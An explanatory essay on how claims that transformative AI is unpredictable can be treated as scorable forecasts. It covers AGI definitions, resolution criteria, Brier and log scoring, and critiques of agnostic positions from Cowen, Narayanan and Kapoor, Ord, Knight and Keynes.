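# Claims that transformative AI is unpredictable, treated as forecasts that can be scored

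## What a forecast about advanced AI is, and how forecasts are scored

Many people say that nobody can know when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. It is hard to name an event that would prove them wrong, because their claim is compatible with AI arriving next year, in 2045, or not for a century. By contrast, someone who says that advanced AI will not arrive before 2060 is wrong if it arrives in 2045. Because the first claim is about what people can know, the evidence that bears on it is the record of whether people who put dates and probabilities on AI have done better than a crude rule of thumb would have. Reading that record requires a definition of advanced AI, some other vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

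### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) used it in this sense in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition is based on AI's effect on society and doesn't specify what kind of machine would cause it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who came across the term misunderstood it.

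Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and describes the timeline to AGI as uncertain.

A system could meet the definition of AGI years before anything like an industrial revolution followed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity or the labour market. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors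 did, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. Still, on their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Small changes of wording can matter as much as the choice between these concepts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later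 date to economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored the instruction. Grace and colleagues list other possible reasons, such as that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but say they do not know the cause. Their 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced a gap of more than sixty years.

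In the same year, researchers in the same field can give two answers a lifetime apart to the question of when advanced AI will arrive, even if they don't disagree about the technology.

### A timeline as a curve

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI capability arrives. The plainest way to write one down is as a cumulative curve, which gives for each date the probability that the capability has arrived by then. The curve can only rise or stay level as the dates get later, and it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think that the capability will never arrive. Here are five points on the curve of an invented forecaster, Ines:

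| By the end of | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

Her median is 2036, where the curve crosses 50%. Her 25% and 75% quantiles are 2031 and 2050, so she puts half of her probability between those years. She gives 15% to arrival after 2100 or no arrival at all. Newspapers would report that Ines "predicts 2036", which is misleading because she thinks a later date is exactly as likely as an earlier one, and an arrival in 2045 would not surprise her.

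Surveys build curves of this sort from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the question about every task, the fixed-years method put the 50% point 34 years away and the fixed-probabilities method put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate.

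Some published medians also assume that the event happens, a condition that is easy to overlook. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments), asked about AGI before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave it an 80% chance and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. An expert with exactly those views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their probability would reach 50% some years later, before 2065.

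### Resolution criteria

A forecast curve is useful only if the event it describes is well defined. Resolution criteria are the written rule for deciding whether that event has happened. The expert panel's rule defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event happens when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. This relies on human judgement, but the judges are named beforehand.

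Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one. Among other things, the general system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify it as a machine, and be able to direct the assembly of a complex model car. At one point in 2026, the crowd's median was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Late in 2026, the median on the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 15 April 2030. The gap between the medians for the two definitions is several times larger than that drift.

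Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform must choose concrete, checkable conditions, and that these are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and so easier to meet, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier. A good score on the model-car question is evidence about that question, and it would take a further argument to show how much it tells us about an industrial revolution.

Having no criteria is worse. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) reports that the field reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions. By others, today's systems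 still lack essential abilities. Nobody can now grade a 2020 forecast that said only that AGI would come by 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. This forecast has a date and a number, and readers will soon be able to check it. The same report also forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, but that criterion is harder to check. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best humans and have no AI. No company has to make that choice or reveal which option it would prefer, so graders would first need to agree on an observable substitute.

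### Scoring a single forecast

Suppose Ines gives a 20% probability to an event with clear criteria and a deadline. Let *p* be her probability and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (*p* − *y*)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores.

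| Ines said 20% | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Log score | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |

Her score is much worse if the event happens, but that does not refute her forecast, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If she had said 0% and the event happened, she would have received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the tournament site Good Judgement Open grades people by the Brier score and Metaculus by the log score.

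The same arithmetic works for a whole timeline, because a cumulative curve is a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each date. Suppose the capability in Ines's first table arrives in 2033. Her 10% for 2028 and 25% for 2031 are scored against an outcome of 0, and her figures for the three later dates are scored against an outcome of 1. The five Brier scores are 0.01, 0.06, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.02, for an average of 0.08. The continuous ranked probability score extends this method to cover every date instead of five. If the capability has not arrived by the end of 2028, a grader can score only the first entry at that point, and learns very little from it.

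### Why these rules reward honesty

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not improve their scores by being dishonest, in 1950.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Let Ines believe that the probability is *q* and report *p*. With probability *q* she will score (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* she will score *p*², so she expects

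*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If she believes 20% and reports 20%, her expected score is 0.16. If she reports 5% to look hard-headed, it rises to 0.1825, and if she reports 50% to look open-minded, it rises to 0.25. Under the log score, she also does best on average by reporting what she believes, though the penalty is different.

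Some scoring rules that look just as sensible have defects. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), a study of forecasts of extreme temperatures, warns that some scores similar to the Brier score are not proper. Suppose a rule uses the plain gap between *p* and *y*, without squaring it. If Ines believes the probability is 20%, she expects a score of 0.32 from reporting 20% and 0.20 from reporting zero. Lower scores are better, so the rule rewards her for reporting zero. Another method is to mark forecasts simply right or wrong. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this method as proper but not strictly proper, because it considers only which side of 50% a forecast falls on and so scores 1% and 49% the same.

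### Calibration, baselines and skill

A grader cannot tell a good forecaster from a lucky one by a single event. Over many events, a grader can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If Ines is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events she gave a 20% chance should have happened. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

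Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If six of twenty questions turn out yes, a forecaster who gave 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish those six from the rest. Her average Brier score is 0.21. Ines gave 50% to ten of the questions, five of which came true, and 10% to the other ten, one of which came true. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average is better, at 0.17, because she separated the likelier questions from the less likely.

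The woman who always said 30% is serving here as a baseline, a simple forecast against which to compare others. Weather forecasters often use the long-run frequency of the event in question, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does. For technology the usual choices are "no change" and "the trend continues". Skill measures the improvement over the baseline:

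skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

Ines's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19. A perfect forecaster would get 1, and one who only matched the baseline would get 0. Someone who entered 50% for all twenty questions would average 0.25 and have a skill of −0.19, which is worse than the baseline.

Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the scores they are built from are, as *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) notes. The distortion is very large with a single question. Suppose the baseline forecast is 10% and Ines believes the probability is 20%. If the event does not happen, her honest forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the baseline's is 0.01, which gives her a skill of −3 because the baseline's score is the divisor. If the event happens, her honest forecast gives her a skill of only 0.21. To maximise her expected skill, she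 should report about 0.3%. Averaging her scores and the baseline's over many questions before dividing reduces this incentive. Ranking people by their skill on one question about AGI would favour those who had understated their odds.

### The speaker without a number

Suppose four people are asked whether a system will meet the expert panel's definition of AGI by the end of 2035. Two of them answer with probabilities.

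| Answer | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| "20%" | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| "A distant possibility" | none | none | none | none |
| "Nobody can know" | none | none | none | none |

The blanks are there because the last two speakers stated no probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution that the forecaster states, and without one there is no *p* to square or take the logarithm of. A grader would have to guess the number. One listener hears 2% in "a distant possibility" and another hears 20%, and if the answer is yes, those readings give Brier scores of 0.96 and 0.64. The speaker can also stress "possibility" afterwards if the event happens and "distant" if it does not.

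The fourth speaker has a better defence. They declined on purpose, and may say that giving any figure would mean claiming knowledge that nobody has. That may be true, but without a figure they can have no calibration or skill, good or bad, while the people who answered 60% and 20% risk looking foolish in 2036. Yet the fourth speaker will still save for a pension, choose a career or advise a government, and it is hard to see how they could do any of that sensibly without treating some dates as likelier than others. Is the refusal a third option beside a high number and a low one, or is it an unstated forecast?

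## What people mean when they say that AI cannot be predicted

People who say that nobody can predict advanced AI may be making any of at least five claims, and evidence that would refute one of them may not affect another. Someone who refuses to give a number may still be making an implicit forecast, depending on which claim they mean.

| Claim | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Personal ignorance | I don't know. |
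| No demonstrated skill | Nobody has shown that they can forecast this far ahead. |
| No justified probability | Any number would be a guess. |
| Unknown date | It is coming, but nobody can say when. |
| Wide distribution | It could take three years or a hundred, and these are the odds. |

Agnostic claims are statements that people cannot know the date or effects of advanced AI, or cannot put probabilities on them. A wide probability distribution is a borderline case, because people who hold one often start by saying that AI cannot be predicted but do give probabilities. A prediction that advanced AI will come late or never is a sceptical forecast, not an agnostic claim, though people often confuse the two.

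### Personal ignorance

On 13 January 2026, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year*, a commentator admitted to having "no idea" whether AGI or humanoid robots would arrive that year. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had made bold predictions for 2025, and the commentator judged that none had come true. The commentator reasoned that if they couldn't work it out, an outsider probably couldn't either. The admission covers two events in one year, and the commentator went on to predict other things for the same year.

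A commentator who says "I don't know" about the future of AI is describing their own state of mind, so hardly anything that happens in AI could refute the statement. It could be refuted by evidence about the commentator. For example, if they would happily have bet a month's salary against AGI arriving by December, they did have some idea of when it would arrive.

People easily slide from this modest statement to a much bigger one. In May 2023, the online magazine The Free Press reprinted an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen (2023). In a foreword, the editor asked whether the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was right to warn about the technology, and answered: "I don't know. None of us do." Unlike the first sentence of that answer, the second is a claim about Hinton and everyone else who has studied the matter, so it needs evidence.

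### No demonstrated skill

Cowen had first published the essay as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on 27 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. He was responding to people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. He argued mainly from history that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. He wrote that no one is good at predicting the long-term or even the medium-term outcomes of radical technologies, though people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly". He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism".

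He also argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss AI, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. This may well be true, but it isn't agnostic, because it implies that forecasters overestimate the chance of catastrophe.

Cowen's claim is narrower than "AI cannot be predicted" because it is about what AI would do, not when it would arrive. He did not say how many years he meant by "medium-term". He also made forecasts in the same essay, including that AI would very likely upset most established arrangements and that the good would considerably outweigh the bad.

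His historical examples are also weaker than they look. Nobody in the 1450s collected dated predictions about printing and checked them later. The case shows that no one demonstrated skill, which leaves open whether anyone could have. (The philosopher Karl Popper, to whom Cowen alludes, had a stronger argument that people cannot foresee new knowledge even in principle.)

The natural test of Cowen's claim is whether forecasters can beat a simple baseline, over a decade or so, in predicting what a radical technology does to society. If they can, he should give the claim up. He has similarly questioned what would change his opponents' minds. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that people who expect catastrophe to arrive with no warning in the markets are admitting that nothing that happens beforehand will persuade anyone.

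The evidence so far is only partly relevant to that. Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But 18 months is probably short-term in Cowen's sense, and Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, not of its consequences.

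In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to look like up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but found that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This supports Cowen on social outcomes and is evidence against the view that AI's capabilities are unforeseeable over five years. But Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and people remember his essay partly because so much of it came true.

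In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on 8 July 2026, Cowen (2026) still said that people should be "broadly agnostic" about a change this big. He doubted that anyone was qualified to judge whether the race between AI companies would keep accelerating. Yet in the same talk he suggested that about two-thirds of a certain class of well-paid, rule-following professionals would lose their position over 20 to 25 years. According to Fortune (2026), he had told a conference in May that "AI will not bring mass unemployment". A keynote summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a forecast that AI will raise economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

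These are medium-term forecasts about a radical technology, and he had said no one is good at making those. He could reconcile them with his agnosticism by saying that he is unsure whether the change will go well but fairly sure of its rough size. That position fits the 2026 talk better than the 2023 essay. He has also drawn opposite conclusions from his agnosticism. In 2023, he treated it as a reason not to be impressed by people's fears about AI. In the 2026 talk, he said that an agnostic ought to be worried, because things can always get worse. A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told worriers to buy options that pay out if markets fall. He suspected they hadn't done so because they sensed that AI "really won't be that bad after all", and he called those "words to live by".

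### No justified probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different complaint, which is about the reasons behind forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on 26 July 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they objected to basing public policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They did not object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a help to companies. But they argued that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models. They also argued that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways.

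Induction means estimating from past cases. An insurer works out a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that how much it takes varies. Different datasets might change a car-accident estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Wars and treaties are harder to estimate this way, and extinction by AI is unlike anything on record. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

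Deduction means working out an event's probability from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts, with some induction mixed in. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and they use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin global agriculture. For AI, several researchers have guessed how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that AGI would need roughly as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than the asteroid ones, and even a correct figure would not show whether we would lose control of AGI.

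That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that this amounts to guesswork comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

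| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of the 75th-percentile expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100. That is a dramatic comparison, since the groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight. This is still a large gap after months of argument, and the organisers reported that few participants had changed their minds. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about how AI might behave, not quantitative models.

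A forecaster without a method could still point to a good track record, as people do in geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's forecast of an alien landing, and that AI extinction is about as far removed from the questions forecasters have been tested on. They add that exaggerating very small risks barely affects a forecaster's score.

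Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to AI forecasting in general. They wrote that forecasting milestones, such as benchmark results or economic impacts, was "more achievable and meaningful", because these events are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build a relevant record. They agreed with Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but objected that the question's criteria, based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, were too weak to mean much for policy.

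### Hickman's reply

On 20 August 2024, Molly Hickman argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help people communicate, reason about events with no clear reference class, and stake their reputations on what they say. Hickman worked at Metaculus and had earlier worked at the institute that ran the tournament.

Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera ran a headline saying that it would not happen. Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on the day Biden spoke, and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. These probabilities were far more informative than phrases like "distinct possibility". The example is weak evidence about forecasting extinction, though, because Russia had sent troops into Ukraine eight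 years earlier, which gave forecasters a precedent.

Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The optimist, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The example is meant to show how numbers make clear where people differ, but the optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the optimist's original estimate. The mistake still helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the optimist had said "negligible" instead of giving a number.

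Hickman's strongest argument concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's own statements. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. Hickman asked how much the risk would increase and what the range was. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they need only the direction of an effect, they would still have to justify that direction to the sceptic, who by their own account accepts only induction, deduction or a forecaster's judgement.

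The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Hickman shows that numerical forecasts are useful in discussion, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government may restrict people's freedom because of them. Hickman also says that identifying the precursors of a catastrophe matters more than the details of the extinction forecasts, which is close to the milestone forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

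Narayanan and Kapoor call their objection empirical and say their position could in theory change, "though we aren't holding our breath". They should withdraw the objection if researchers built a model of how people could lose control of AI and tested its parts separately, as scientists have done with the asteroid model. Another good reason to withdraw it would be a tournament in which experts and superforecasters named beforehand the evidence that would change their forecasts, saw some of it arrive, and ended up with similar forecasts.

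As of September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational works, but they have made many forecasts since writing it. In April 2025, they described the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, as partly "a prediction about the foreseeable future of AI". In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-authors, some of whom expect much faster change, predicted that existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028 and that AI would stay unsuitable for settings that demand high assurance until at least the end of 2029. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that reorganising work around AI had barely begun and would take decades unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI that improves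 itself. In a later note, he predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not produce such a discontinuity.

These statements are about the speed of economic change, not extinction, so they don't contradict the 2024 essay. But they are in tension with the pair's 2025 guide, which describes AI's social effects three to five years ahead as "anyone's guess".

### Unknown date

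Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they decline to say when people will build it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls". They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to understand that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. When he helped to warn the American government in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They consider the danger of superhuman AI an easy call and the date of its arrival a hard one.

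Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about dates with two cases in which forecasters were surprised. The Metaculus crowd's estimate for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far off. They are right about that, but in both cases forecasters expected things too late. If that pattern were reliable, people could correct for it by making their predicted dates earlier, and the date would be more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

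The analogy with Szilard is weaker for predicting the outcome. Szilard had a physical mechanism that other physicists could check. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the outcome as an easy call, but they rely on an argument about how a superhuman AI would behave, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a reliable theory of that.

A group of forecasters who repeatedly dated AI breakthroughs correctly, years ahead, would refute the claim that such dates cannot be predicted. The decisive evidence against the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone would be a superhuman AI that acted freely for years and did no great harm, but if that claim is right, people would be dead before they could observe this. A fairer test before then is whether methods for controlling weaker AI systems keep working on stronger ones. Delay alone would not refute either claim, because neither includes a deadline.

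Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts an event but not its consequences. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over AI research from end to end, and sees a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" after that. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, forecast the consequences but not the date.

### Wide distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord opens Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) by writing, "No-one knows when AI will begin having transformative impacts upon the world," and then gives his own forecast. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. That means roughly a 10% chance before 2029, 40% between then and 2038, 40% over the following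 nine decades, and 10% later or never.

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people give very different dates, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that most of them are wrong. Many of those people are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, whom the press associates with 2027, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears all this and says, "you have no idea when it will happen". He thinks that is a pretty good summary, better than "four years", though it understates how much information the curve contains.

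Ord can say that arrival before 2029 is a quarter as likely as arrival between 2029 and 2038. Someone with literally no idea could not say that, and a grader can score him on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander similarly forecasts how long AI will take to go from human-level to clearly superhuman. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year, 50% that it will take less than four years, and 75% that it will take less than ten.

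A single event can hardly refute a forecast as wide as Ord's, since nearly any arrival date falls within its interval, but narrower forecasts can outscore it. If they keep doing so over the years, Ord should narrow his. He should also narrow it if the disagreement that justifies its width goes away. Ord cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as someone with a broad forecast and a median of 2032, but in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved to expecting superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that many others revised their dates after the evaluation organisation METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But the panel of experts whose median for AGI was 2050 had answered only that spring, and much of the disagreement would have to disappear before it stopped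 justifying a forecast as wide as Ord's.

### Late or never

In a list of predictions for 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The economist Bryan Caplan has gone further and staked money. As he explains in Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Both men are sceptics rather than agnostics, and to their credit, they have made forecasts that can be proved wrong.

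A person can be agnostic on one question and make sceptical forecasts on another. Narayanan, for example, is agnostic about extinction but makes sceptical forecasts about the speed of economic change. It is a mistake, however, to offer ignorance as support for a forecast on the same question. Someone who says "Nobody knows when AGI will come, so there is no need to prepare for it this decade" starts with an agnostic claim and ends with a sceptical forecast, without justifying the step.

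### Phrases that are hard to place

In 2026, leaders and chief scientists of several major AI laboratories signed a statement, which Clark reprinted, saying that they might be close to automating AI research and that it was "hard to predict exactly how much" this would speed up progress. The signatories clearly expected a speedup but were unsure of its size, as the word "exactly" indicates.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI's social effects as "anyone's guess". Taken literally, this means that specialists will predict those effects no better than anyone else, which is a claim about forecasting skill, not about whether forecasts are justified. Someone could test it by asking specialists and members of the public what social effects chatbots will have in 2030 and comparing their scores.

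Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", which could mean far off in time or improbable. If he meant far off, he was making a sceptical forecast that clashes with his statement that the present calm would end "probably pretty soon". So he must have meant improbable. He added that all possibilities are distant and one of them has to happen, so the most sensible reading is that any single future, described in detail, is improbable.

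This is also what he meant by "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", which is true but has little bearing on the risk he was discussing, because many different scenarios could end in extinction. Suppose someone lists a hundred detailed futures and gives each a 1% chance. If AI destroys humanity in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30%, even though each future is unlikely.

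## Deep uncertainty and the argument that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability that AI will cause extinction. Their argument continues one that economists began a century ago, that people lack the records or theory needed to assign probabilities to certain events. Some philosophers later made the stronger claim that no amount of evidence could be enough, because the future depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

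### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight concluded that business profit comes from situations in which nobody knows the odds. If owners knew the odds of every outcome, they could pool their losses, as insurers do, and treat them as an ordinary cost. Competition would then eliminate profit.

Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die from its six equal faces. An insurer can count how many houses of a certain type have burned down. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because no other case is similar enough, and has to make an estimate. Knight called the gambler's and the insurer's situations "risk" and the manufacturer's "uncertainty". By his test, the arrival of AGI is a case of uncertainty, since there are no earlier arrivals to count.

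Knight wrote that manufacturers judge both their probability of success and how far to trust that judgement, though people often cite him as if he thought probabilities were useless for unique events. For a single decision, he saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He also noticed that when an event has no reference class, the predictor's earlier judgements may still form one, because employers judge a manager's opinion by how the manager's earlier opinions turned out. Forecasting tournaments identify superforecasters in much the same way. But Knight thought people judge this reliability within a particular field, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI.

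Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of almost the same name, treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. About the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention, he wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever ..." In the next sentence, which is quoted less often, he added that practical people have to act anyway, and so behave exactly as if they had calculated the probabilities. He thought they did this by assuming that present conditions would continue, trusting current prices and copying one another, and that their expectations could therefore change suddenly and violently.

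Keynes was probably right that nobody in February 1937 could calculate the probability of a European war, but it was still reasonable to think one more likely than a war between Britain and the United States. He had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that people can sometimes rank probabilities that they cannot put numbers on. Even a rough ranking of possible dates for AGI by likelihood would be more informative than "we simply do not know".

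In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defend Knight and Keynes. They call COVID-19 a classic example of an event with no probability. People knew that pandemics were likely, but did not know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Kay and King think that putting subjective probabilities on all possible events leads to "spurious precision".

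The Wuhan example is less persuasive than it looks, because health ministers needed to know how likely a pandemic was in the next decade, not the probability of an outbreak in one city in one month. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in about a hundred years implies roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one in any given decade. Calling a pandemic "likely" also gives a probability, only a vaguer one. AGI is harder to forecast than a pandemic because it has no earlier occurrences, but asking whether it will arrive by 2035 is much closer to asking whether a pandemic will occur within a decade than to asking whether an outbreak will occur in Wuhan in a particular month.

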